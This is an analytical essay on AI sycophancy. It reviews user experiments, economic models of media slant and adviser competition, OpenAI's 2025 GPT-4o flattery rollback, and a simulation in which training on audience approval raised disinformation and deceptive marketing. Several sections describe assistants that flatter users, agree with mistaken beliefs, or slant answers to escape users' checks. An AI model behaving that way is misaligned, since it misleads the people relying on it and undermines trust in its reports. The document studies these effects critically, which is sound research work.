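The choice of comparison probably explains part of the harm that Cheng and colleagues found. Their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models do, so the disapproving chatbot was the unusual one, and much of the difference may come from people who changed their minds after it told them they were wrong. An additional study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* supports this reading. When 1,099 people discussed conflicts with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. But if people take neutral replies as approval,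 a neutral chatbot could be doing some of the same damage, and researchers would need a group with no chatbot to detect it.

A second explanation is that people want some agreement, but only up to a point. They prefer a chatbot that agrees to one that challenges them or stays neutral, and they prefer an ordinary assistant to a strictly accurate one. More flattery than an ordinary assistant gives does not appeal to them more and may put them off slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. Their survey of 102 models fits this idea. It found no significant trend since 2024, and none of the models was as sycophantic as the chatbot with the extra instruction, although providers could easily supply more flattery.

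The topic also matters. People lose very little by hearing that they misjudged a tax bill, but they may have to think less of themselves if they hear that they treated their sister badly. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence in their moral tasks too, but these involved small sums and strangers. They accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, and give politics as a possible example.

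*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of sycophancy in political conversations. Naveed and Fain cite its finding that sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the study covered four highly polarised issues and found no effect from standard models, though more explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models sometimes shifted attitudes. So even in politics, the evidence of harm comes mostly from chatbots that flatter more than ordinary ones do.

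The three-week trial found little sign that constant validation inflates people's opinion of themselves, another worry among researchers. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves no higher against the average person than users of the neutral one did. They tended to rate themselves slightly higher against people in their lives, but this difference could be due to chance.

These studies measure different things, and people can like an assistant without learning from it. In Batista and Griffiths's number task, the chatbot that confirmed people's guesses raised their confidence, but few of them found the rule. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people lost confidence in their opinion after 13.9% of conversations with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. Losing confidence benefits someone who is overconfident, but it may be unpleasant.

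The benefits of a less agreeable assistant can also be hard to see. Naveed and Fain asked another 198 people to draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions and revise. The emails improved most with the objective version, by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and least with the strongly sycophantic one, by 0.24. But final quality did not differ significantly between versions, and the emails were simple ones, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones. If users gain only slightly from a more honest assistant on everyday tasks, they have little reason to put up with its disagreement.

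People sometimes prefer the conversations they learn more from. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment enjoyed conversations more in the tasks where they also found them more useful, and they rated the extra-flattering chatbot lower on both enjoyment and usefulness. Many of those tasks paid a bonus for a good decision, and people may value accuracy more when they expect a mistake to cost them money.

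### What people say and what they choose

Most of this evidence consists of ratings. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Participants did not have to act on their answers, and someone who has just enjoyed a conversation may be generous. Each participant had also seen only one kind of reply, so they were not choosing between alternatives. The experiment with three unlabelled chatbots is better in this respect because people tried all three before picking one.

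In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants chose after each chat whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. They knew that the researchers would carry out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of them. Participants chose the same chatbot 65% of the time. Extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, which is only marginally significant. It also lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and of enjoyment by 0.03 points on five-point scales. These effects are tiny, and the safest conclusion is that extra sycophancy did not make the chatbot more popular.

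In this experiment, the unpaid ratings moved in the same direction as the incentivised choice, so the incentive can't explain why its result differs from those of the other studies. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that people claim to want flattery but reject it when the choice is real. The comparison is a better explanation, since the alternative to heavy flattery here was moderate flattery. The incentive was also weak, with a 1% chance of affecting one short conversation.

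Conlon and Schwardmann's result is evidence against demand for more sycophancy, but they note that it does not mean people dislike sycophancy as such. They did not offer anyone a chatbot that flattered less than usual, so their experiments did not test whether users would choose an honest system over an ordinary one with something at stake.

In one of their comparisons, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to keep GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o, almost four times the effect of extra flattery. A provider with a noticeably better model might therefore be able to make it somewhat more honest and still keep its users. An honest model that is less capable than its rivals would have two disadvantages.

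### Whether noticing flattery lowers trust

People seem to be bad at recognising flattering systems, though they might turn away from those they do recognise. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write down their impressions of the chatbot, and 7% of those who had used the sycophantic version called it objective, unbiased or something similar, compared with 8% for the disapproving version, a difference that was not significant. The remarks were spontaneous, so these figures understate how many people held that view, but they give no sign that users could tell the two versions apart by how fair they seemed.

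Obvious praise may be easier to spot than quiet agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment on attitudes to self-driving cars (Sun and Wang 2026, *Be friendly, not friends*) in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own data, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's decisions better than flattering language did. A provider could therefore remove the gushing compliments that users complain about and keep the agreement, which does more to mislead.

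People who distrust chatbots in general can still come away from a conversation with one surer that they were right. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its answer worse, but its approval swayed them just as much.

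Some people who notice flattery don't mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines comments by ChatGPT users who had recognised its sycophancy. Many were unhappy, including one who worried about people who become isolated because ChatGPT keeps telling them that the friends who try to guide them "are the problem". Others welcomed the validation, compared it to established methods in psychotherapy, or credited it with real improvements in someone's mental health. The comments cannot show how common each reaction is, but they show that a label reading "this assistant tends to agree with you" would not drive everyone away.

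None of the experiments described here tested such a label. Participants who chose between chatbots did not know which one was designed to flatter, so their choices reflect how the conversations felt, not what people would do if they knew. This gap is serious because everything in the previous section that favours a small honest share depends on users knowing which source is honest.

### Who would choose an honest system

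The most direct estimate of an honest provider's audience comes from the trial of three chatbots, where 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or the challenging one. That minority is large enough to support a business. However, everyone in the experiment had to try all three chatbots. Outside it, people can stay with the first assistant they use, and someone content with a flattering one may never find out that they would have preferred another. The topics were personal, which probably favoured the sycophantic chatbot. But neither alternative was fully honest, since one avoided taking sides and the other challenged people by design.

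Demand for an honest assistant probably varies with the question. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they wanted to use an AI conversation on that task or save it for a later one. People wanted help more often with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. An honest assistant can show its value on a tax calculation, where a mistake eventually comes to light, but a user who asks about a quarrel with a partner may never learn that the advice was one-sided.

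The people most misled by flattery may also be the least likely to choose an honest system. No experiment here tests this directly, but an honest system contradicts only users who are wrong, so if contradiction puts people off at all, it puts off the users whom the system could correct.

A rough calculation shows how this could add up. Suppose 1,000 people use an honest assistant, 300 of whom are always mistaken about what they ask. Suppose 80% of users return after an answer that agrees with them, but only 71% after one that contradicts them. This gap applies the 13% difference in ratings that Cheng and colleagues found to return rates. After five rounds, 229 of the 700 accurate users remain but only 54 of the 300 mistaken ones, so the mistaken users' share of the audience falls from 30% to 19%. The true effect could be smaller, because ratings are not return rates and the contradicting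 chatbot in that experiment was unfairly harsh. It would also be smaller if the assistant persuaded some of the 300.

People's beliefs about the flatterer may make this worse. In the experiment on human and AI sources, approval had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, making them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. So the users most affected by flattery may also be the least inclined to seek a second opinion.

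The evidence on economic decisions points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that people turn to AI in the tasks where it helps them least, and found none. If anything, advice brought people closer together in the tasks where they had asked for it. Heavy users were not more easily misled either, since those who used AI at least weekly benefited more from the ordinary chatbot than those who used it less. However, these results concern who asks for AI advice at all, not which assistant they choose.

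The bias is therefore likely to be strongest in personal and political matters, where contradiction hurts and mistakes are hard to prove. On practical questions, people who are wrong often want to find out, and an honest system can attract them by being useful. Someone who relies on it for their taxes may later ask it about other subjects, such as their marriage, and could get an honest answer they would not have sought.

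## How competition for approval pushes providers towards agreement

Providers compete for users while deciding how readily their assistants contradict people. This competition can push providers towards agreement, because users may enjoy it or take it as a sign that an assistant is good. Competition would favour honest systems if users wanted only accuracy and could recognise it. A provider can also make its assistant more agreeable without meaning to, by training it on users' reactions.

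### When users enjoy agreement

Economists studied this problem in newspapers long before chatbots existed. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed but also dislike blatant distortion. A story annoys such a reader by departing from their belief and by departing from the facts, and each annoyance grows with the square of the gap. Let *b* be the reader's belief, *d* the facts, *k* the strength of the taste for confirmation and *m* the strength of the dislike of slant. The story that annoys the reader least is then a weighted average of belief and fact:

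(*kb* + *md*) / (*k* + *m*).

Suppose a reader believes that crime rose by 10% last year, when it actually rose by 2%, and that *k* and *m* both equal 1. The most pleasing story gives the impression of a 6% rise. Its penalty is 16 for contradicting the reader plus 16 for slant, or 32, compared with 64 for an accurate story.

If all readers share this belief, adding a second newspaper does not make reporting more accurate. Both papers choose the same slant and cut their prices to zero, since the model has no printing costs. With both papers free, an honest newcomer would have to pay people to read it.

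If readers disagree with one another, competition makes each paper more slanted. Suppose beliefs range evenly from −1 to 1, the facts are at 0, and *k* and *m* are still equal. A single paper serving everyone reports 0. Two competing papers report −0.75 and 0.75, though even their most extreme readers would be happiest with −0.5 and 0.5. The papers move this far apart because the distance makes it harder for readers in the middle to switch, which lets both papers charge more. Someone who reads both still gains, because papers in the model slant by leaving out facts, and each prints what the other omits.

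When readers care only about accuracy, even a monopoly newspaper in this model reports the plain facts. Readers' preferences therefore matter more than the number of newspapers. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* similarly notes that competition can help when governments or media companies distort the news, but is less clearly helpful when the audience wants the distortion.

A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, but an AI assistant can slant its answers differently for each user, which makes the result worse. Every conversation then resembles the market in which all readers share a belief, and providers do not need to divide users by opinion. Consulting two sources also stops helping, because two flattering assistants leave out the same facts. Someone leaning towards buying a house hears from both assistants about rising prices but not about repairs. Mullainathan and Shleifer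 did not consider personalised news, but this follows from their assumptions.

Because users dislike slant, a provider that increases agreement beyond some point loses users. This fits experiments in which extra flattery made a chatbot no more popular, and Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. The model therefore predicts a steady, moderate slant that competition does not remove.

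### When agreement looks like quality

Providers can benefit from agreeing with users even if users don't enjoy it. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models people who want only the truth but don't know how good their source is. These people judge the source partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) explains why this is reasonable. When a question has two possible answers and one is more likely, a source that makes mistakes will name the unlikely answer more often than a source that is always right.

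Suppose a user thinks a food supplement is 60% likely to work. The assistant is equally likely to be an expert, which is always right, or an ordinary system, which is right 80% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative, not Gentzkow and Shapiro's.) An expert says "it works" 60% of the time, and an honest ordinary system says so 56% of the time. Hearing "it works" therefore raises the user's estimate of the chance that the assistant is an expert from 50% to 52%, and hearing "it doesn't" lowers it to 48%. If an ordinary system's evidence suggests the supplement doesn't work, its provider gains a little reputation by having it say that it does.

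Later feedback can reverse this. If the user finds out the truth, one wrong answer proves that the assistant is not the expert, while a right answer raises the user's confidence that it is to 56%. Contradicting the user becomes the better policy once the truth is likely enough to come out. How likely that must be depends heavily on how sure the user was initially.

| User's initial belief that the claim is true | Chance of later feedback needed for honest contradiction to pay |
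|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% |
| Over 80% | Contradiction does not pay even if feedback is certain |

The example treats the user's belief as well founded, so in the last row that belief outweighs the ordinary system's evidence, and agreeing is also the best guess. If the user is overconfident and the provider knows it, feedback will favour the honest answer more often than the table shows.

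Users can learn within minutes whether advice about a piece of code was right, but they may never learn whether advice about a family quarrel was. So a provider that cares only about its reputation has good reason to be honest about code and much less reason when the subject is a family quarrel. A rival's answer can also serve as feedback, which is one way competition can bring out the truth.

### When users check only the surprising answers

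Cheng and Reshidi apply the question of reputation to AI and get a different result. They consider a company that advertises a very accurate model and wants to hide that it is less accurate on the user's topic. The model's answers are estimates on a scale, such as a price, instead of choices between two options.

A very accurate model can rely on its own evidence, so its answers are often far from what the user expected, and agreement is not a sign of quality here. A less accurate model has weaker evidence, so it should stay closer to the user's expectation. To make the weaker model look accurate, the company has it exaggerate how far its answers depart from that expectation. In one example from the paper, an honest answer from the advertised model would move 97% of the way from the user's expectation to the model's evidence, while one from the actual model would move 30%. The company's best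 policy is to exaggerate each departure by 80% if nobody checks the answers, by 19% if users check a random quarter of them, and by 6% if users check them all.

When people check only the answers that surprise them, a company with a weaker model benefits from giving answers close to what users already believe. The model's estimates are less accurate, so a check tends to reveal that it is weaker even when it has answered honestly.

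Suppose a user expects a new roof to cost $20,000, while the assistant's honest estimate is $30,000, with a typical error of $7,000. The user checks with a builder 20% of the time if the assistant confirms the $20,000, and 3 percentage points more often for every $1,000 between the assistant's answer and that figure. According to Cheng and Reshidi, when the advertised accuracy is close to perfect, the company does best by minimising the product of the chance of a check and the average squared error that a check would reveal. In the table, errors are measured in thousands of dollars before being squared.

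| Answer | Chance of a check | Average squared error | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (honest) | 50% | 49 | 24.5 |
| $28,000 | 44% | 53 | 23.3 |
| $26,000 | 38% | 65 | 24.7 |
| $20,000 (full agreement) | 20% | 149 | 29.8 |

The company's best answer is about $28,300. A user who expected $40,000 would get an answer of about $31,700, though the honest estimate is $30,000 for both users. This happens even though nobody in the example enjoys or rewards agreement. If the user checked half of all answers regardless of their content, the honest answer would do the least damage. With a better model, whose typical error was $3,000, the company would move its answer towards the user's expectation by only about $300.

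In the paper's example, the chance of a check rises from zero to a quarter as answers become more surprising. The company then shifts about 85% of its answers towards the user's belief and exaggerates the rest. Sycophancy fades when the model is nearly as accurate as advertised. It also fades when the model has almost no information about the topic, because honest answers would stay so close to the user's expectation that they would reveal its weakness.

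Much of this theory depends on the assumption that people check surprising answers more often, which Cheng and Reshidi do not test. They show that a user who only wanted an accurate estimate would check unsurprising answers more often, because in their model a bold answer is more likely to come from an accurate source. Checking surprising answers makes sense if they have more serious consequences, as they do for an employee who is blamed for an error only when it leads to a change of plan. The model also assumes that the company chooses its reporting policy deliberately, and there is no evidence that any provider does this.

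But training could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. If users give a thumbs-down to answers they discover to be wrong, but mostly check the ones that surprise them, they will rarely penalise mistakes that match what they already believe. An assistant trained on those ratings would learn to err towards agreeing with the user.

### Training on approval

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that raters' choices were biased towards agreement, though this bias is probably not the main source of sycophancy. Training on approval can still increase sycophancy, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

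OpenAI had prepared several versions of the update and tested the best ones on a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated users too much and did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April.

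Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not test for sycophancy before release, its other tests looked good, and it gave the favourable user data more weight than its testers' doubts.

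OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up and it also favoured HH, at least during the trial. Someone pleased with bad advice may stay satisfied for years if nothing exposes the mistake.

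The quick reversal is evidence that public embarrassment can restrain a provider, but it worked here because the flattery was absurd and easy to share in a screenshot. Quiet agreement attracts much less ridicule. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going further back would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Users who wanted those improvements got the flattery as well, so the version's popularity is weak evidence that they wanted to be flattered.

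OpenAI has since changed its process. It said it would add sycophancy tests before releases and block a launch over a model's behaviour even if user data looked good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Anthropic already had a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and some of them felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. The company then announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Other users tried to build their own versions of the model, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's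 *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

It is hard to tell how many people wanted the sycophancy itself. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day by the time it was retired. This could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure probably understates the model's appeal, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and users had to pay for it. But users told OpenAI that they valued GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative work, and an honest assistant could offer both. OpenAI responded by adding settings for warmth and enthusiasm to later models. If these settings change only the tone, they could satisfy such users without making answers less accurate.

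In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo is not known to have called for more flattery, but such a goal makes it harder to keep a version that users find cold.

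Legal liability pushes the other way. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before taking his own life. After they sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. Such lawsuits give providers a strong reason to prevent validation that could lead to catastrophic harm. They probably do little to stop an assistant from telling someone that their business plan is sound or their sister is unreasonable, since the harm is small and hard to prove.

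### Competition in simulation

The GPT-4o episode is a single case that involved several changes at once. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effect of training on approval more directly, using simulated audiences. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote two competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, commented on them and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

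On social media, they found that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement gain means that the trained Qwen model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one, instead of the 50% expected by chance. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. In one case, a news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80.

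Llama, trained in the same way, won 52.4% of its contests, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. This was the one exception in ten comparisons across both models, both training methods and all the kinds of harm El and Zou measured. In the other nine, harm rose on average. The paper's summary also reports a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. These pairs are less informative because the gain and the harm in each come from different trained models.

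The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But the average rise in social media disinformation shrank from 71% to 9%, and the rise in election disinformation disappeared.

El and Zou's simulation shows that training on approval may increase falsehood even when models are explicitly told to stay truthful, but not how large the effect would be with real people. The simulated readers saw only the messages and could not check them, whereas real readers, as El and Zou point out, may know the facts and punish false claims. In a test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that the simulation predicted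 which pitches appeal to people, but the test covered only sales and did not measure whether people noticed false claims.

The experiment also did not measure sycophancy itself, because the models wrote for a whole audience and did not respond to one person's views. But it does show that approval and accuracy can diverge during training. An assistant that adapts to each user has even more ways to win approval, including ones that would put off everyone else.

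Consumer law and provider policy also place some limits on this competition. US consumer law prohibits deceptive sales practices, which may cover one trained model's claim that a watch case was silicone when the product description did not mention the material. OpenAI's service refused to train a model on El and Zou's election data, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

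### Where an honest provider can survive

An honest provider competes best where users discover mistakes quickly. In coding, users see failures for themselves, so an assistant that approves a faulty program soon loses its reputation. A more capable model also helps, since a provider whose model is as accurate as advertised gains little from slanting its answers.

Professional buyers should favour honesty for a similar reason. A bank or law firm loses money when it acts on a wrong answer, and before signing a contract it can test an assistant on questions whose answers it already knows. If it chooses those questions without regard to what its staff expect, it is as likely to catch mistakes they would agree with as mistakes that would surprise them. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, this kind of checking removes the reason to flatter, though a slight tendency to exaggerate remains. This argument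 is theoretical, and none of the studies described here measured whether professional buyers get more honest assistants. Feedback on some professional questions is also slow, so a manager who asks whether a five-year strategy is sound may have changed jobs before the result is known.

The pressure to conform is strongest in personal, political and spiritual matters, where feedback on accuracy is rare and the law seldom intervenes. Anthropic was trying to reduce sycophancy but still found far more of it than average in conversations about relationships and spirituality, so such efforts evidently do not remove the difference between subjects.

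Even there, an honest provider can keep the large minority of users who don't want to be simply affirmed. It may have to accept a smaller audience, which is easier if it earns its money elsewhere, for example from companies that pay for coding. It would also have to resist using consumers' ratings to decide how its assistant handles disagreement.

Most people use the same assistant for questions where they would probably discover a mistake on their own and for questions where they probably wouldn't. A provider can be honest about the first kind and agreeable about the second, so competition is likely to give people a high share of honest answers about their code and taxes, but a low share about their marriage or politics.

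## When competition makes biased advisers reveal the truth

In the models of news and reputation, competition often leaves slant in place or makes it worse. In other economic models, competition can lead advisers to tell the truth even when all of them would like to mislead. If this applied to AI assistants, people might not need any honest systems.

### Advisers who can hide facts but not invent them

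*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers who want to influence a decision and can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. It finds that a sceptical, well-informed decision-maker may learn everything relevant even without competition between advisers.

One everyday example in Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) is a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's low lifetime costs. Suppose the shop also has repair records that he doesn't mention. A sceptical buyer concludes that the records must be bad, because a salesman with good ones would have shown them. A salesman with average records therefore does better to show them than to let the buyer assume the worst. Silence then suggests below-average records, so sellers with slightly poor records show theirs too. In the end only sellers with the very worst records stay silent,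 and buyers can infer from this how bad the records are.

The buyer has to know that the records exist and which furnace the salesman wants to sell. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for people who know less, but that it can make up for their ignorance if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. A salesman from a rival shop will bring up the repair records, so the buyer doesn't have to suspect anything.

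Sycophantic assistants that choose only pleasing facts also hide evidence without forging it. Someone leaning towards buying a house could hear both sides by asking an estate agent's chatbot and a letting agency's chatbot. They wouldn't hear both sides from two flattering general-purpose assistants, because both would choose facts that favour buying. The user could still treat weak arguments for buying as a bad sign, but would need to know how strong the best ones could have been.

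### Advisers who might share the user's interests

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) shows that competition can also work between advisers who usually want the same thing. In Bayesian persuasion, an adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to report in each situation, and the listener knows the rule. A deployed AI model is roughly like this, since its training largely fixes how it will answer. In the paper's setting, the listener compares the advisers' rules and then consults only one adviser.

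In Gradwohl and colleagues' example, a policymaker considers a policy that is equally likely to help or harm. Two experts will find out which. Each has a small chance, say 10%, of wanting what the policymaker wants, and otherwise wants the policy adopted whatever its effects. The experts choose their reporting rules before they learn which goal they have, much as a provider trains a model before knowing which questions will involve the provider's interests.

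A single expert would plan to recommend the policy unless it is harmful and the expert turns out to be unbiased. The policymaker would then be right 55% of the time.

When there are two experts, each would rather be the one consulted, because the other might be unbiased and block a policy the first one wants. So one expert offers a reporting rule that admits harm in a few more cases, and the policymaker picks that expert. The other responds with a rule that admits harm in even more cases, and this continues until both promise to always report the truth.

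The result holds for any chance above zero, whether one in a million or 10%. It fails at exactly zero because both experts then want the policy adopted in every case, so neither cares which of them the policymaker consults or has any reason to be more candid than the other.

| Whom the policymaker consults | How often the decision is right |
|---|---|
| The only expert | 55% |
| The better of two experts | 100% |
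| Both experts | Possibly as little as 59.5% |
| Either of two experts who are certain to be biased | Possibly as little as 50% |

Hearing both experts can be worse than choosing one, because an expert the policymaker will hear anyway gains nothing by being more candid. This suggests that users could put more pressure on AI providers by testing several assistants and then using only the best one than by asking all of them every time.

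The experts must also keep to their rules. In another of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, two lobbyists advise a regulator on e-cigarettes. If they can commit to rules, the regulator always makes the right decision. Otherwise they may reveal nothing, which leaves both lobbyists better off. AI providers can partly commit. A model's behaviour is fixed while it is in use, but a provider can replace the model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

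### A market of differently biased assistants

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, do not require any adviser to share the user's interests, even with a small probability. They model a market for AI assistants in four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model replies at any point in a conversation.
2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the models.
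3. The user and the models each have some information about the situation, and they exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The user takes an action. The user and all the providers receive payoffs that depend on this action and on the facts.

Providers in this model care about what the user does, not whose assistant the user consulted. Collina and colleagues study the market's Nash equilibria, in which no provider could gain by changing only its own rule. They ask whether the user does as well there as with a perfectly aligned provider, whose payoffs are identical to the user's.

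Their main condition, market alignment, concerns the providers as a group. Let *u* be the user's payoff from an action in a given situation, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the payoffs of the *k* providers. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*

is always within a small error ε of *u*. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' interests must nearly match the user's interests.

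The paper illustrates this with doctors who ask AI models which drug to prescribe. Each model comes from a drug company that wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a company gains 6 extra points when the doctor prescribes its drug.

| Drug prescribed | Benefit to the patient | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff | Company C's payoff | Average payoff |
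|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |

Companies A and C would each have the doctor prescribe the wrong drug. But the average of the three companies' payoffs is always 2 points more than the benefit to the patient, because each drug has one company behind it and the biases cancel out. If company B had no model on the market, no weighted average of the other two companies' payoffs would rank drug B first, even though it is the best treatment.

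Suppose the models have led the doctor to prescribe drug A. If any one company switched to telling the whole truth, the doctor would prescribe drug B instead. This would raise the companies' average payoff from 7 to 10, so at least one company must gain from the switch. Here company B gains, because its payoff rises from 5 to 14. A market in which the doctor prescribes drug A is therefore not in equilibrium.

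Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result:

- A fully rational user consults all the models. If a perfectly aligned model could have led the user to the best action, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what that model would have achieved.
- A less calculating user reports their beliefs honestly in every round and picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always the best. This user also does nearly as well as possible, provided that an aligned model could have taught them roughly what each option is worth.
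- A user tries out all the models and then uses only the best one. The user again comes within 2ε of what an aligned model would have achieved, even if that model could not have led them to the best action.

The guarantee for the less calculating user is weak in practice. By the paper's formulas, it can take 90 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure, with 90% probability, that the user's estimates for three options are within a tenth of the payoff scale. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the proof does not show this. Trying out the models and choosing one is much closer to what a company does before it signs a contract.

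A single honest provider whose payoffs match the user's satisfies the market alignment condition, because giving it a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of zero leaves no error. One honest model among a thousand would be enough, since a user who can work out which model gives the best results can choose the honest one. The more surprising claim is that competition can do as well when there is no honest provider.

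This only happens if providers respond to one another. In one of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with a probability of two thirds. The two advisers' interests add up exactly to the judge's. But if each plans as if the judge had no other adviser, the prosecutor always says "guilty" and the lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. If the prosecutor took the lawyer into account, telling the truth would be the better strategy, because it would get all the guilty defendants convicted instead of half.

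### What the experiments tested

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a weighted average of biased models can match a person's preferences better than any single model. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini rated how acceptable the behaviour was in 1,000 moral scenarios, and its ratings stood in for the user's preferences. The same model then rated the scenarios under 100 reworded versions of the instructions, with each version standing in for an imperfect assistant. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single assistant. For film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average ratings, the reduction was 71%.

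The weights mattered, since a simple average of all 100 assistants did worse on films than the best single one. Averaging many assistants' answers is therefore a poor substitute for competition. This isn't a problem for the theory, because users don't need to know the weights.

They also used survey answers from real people in the United States and from nine language models. Combinations of models again matched individuals' opinions better than any one model did, and the match generally improved with more models.

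These tests support the idea that different biases can partly cancel out. But they measured the models' opinions, while the theory concerns the providers' interests. Two models can disagree about a film even when both companies want the same thing from the user. Also, the errors in the moral scenarios came from random rewording, so they were more likely to cancel out than errors with a common cause.

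A separate simulation tested the competition itself, with up to five or six providers and three sets of payoffs, one of which came from film ratings. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum and was often well above it. In most cases, adding a second provider improved the payoff significantly. The simulated users had no private information and received a single message, so the simulation did not resemble a long conversation with a chatbot.

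### Why a shared wish for approval does not cancel out

Drug companies' biases cancel out because each company wants to sell a different drug. AI providers have some biases of this kind, such as favouring their own products. But almost all of them benefit when users are pleased, which pushes their assistants in the same direction for any given user.

Suppose a user is leaning towards breaking off contact with a sister. Apologising would be worth 8 points to the user, and breaking off contact only 5. Each provider values the user's benefit but also gains a bonus if the user follows their original leaning, because satisfied users come back. If the bonus is more than 3 points, every provider prefers the worse decision, and none gains by telling the truth. The providers' payoffs are identical, so any weighted average of them contains the whole bonus. The user's guaranteed payoff therefore drops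 by the full bonus, so a 4-point bonus lowers it from 8 to 4.

Gradwohl and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms, noting that if advisers' aims are perfectly aligned with one another, having several is nearly the same as having one.

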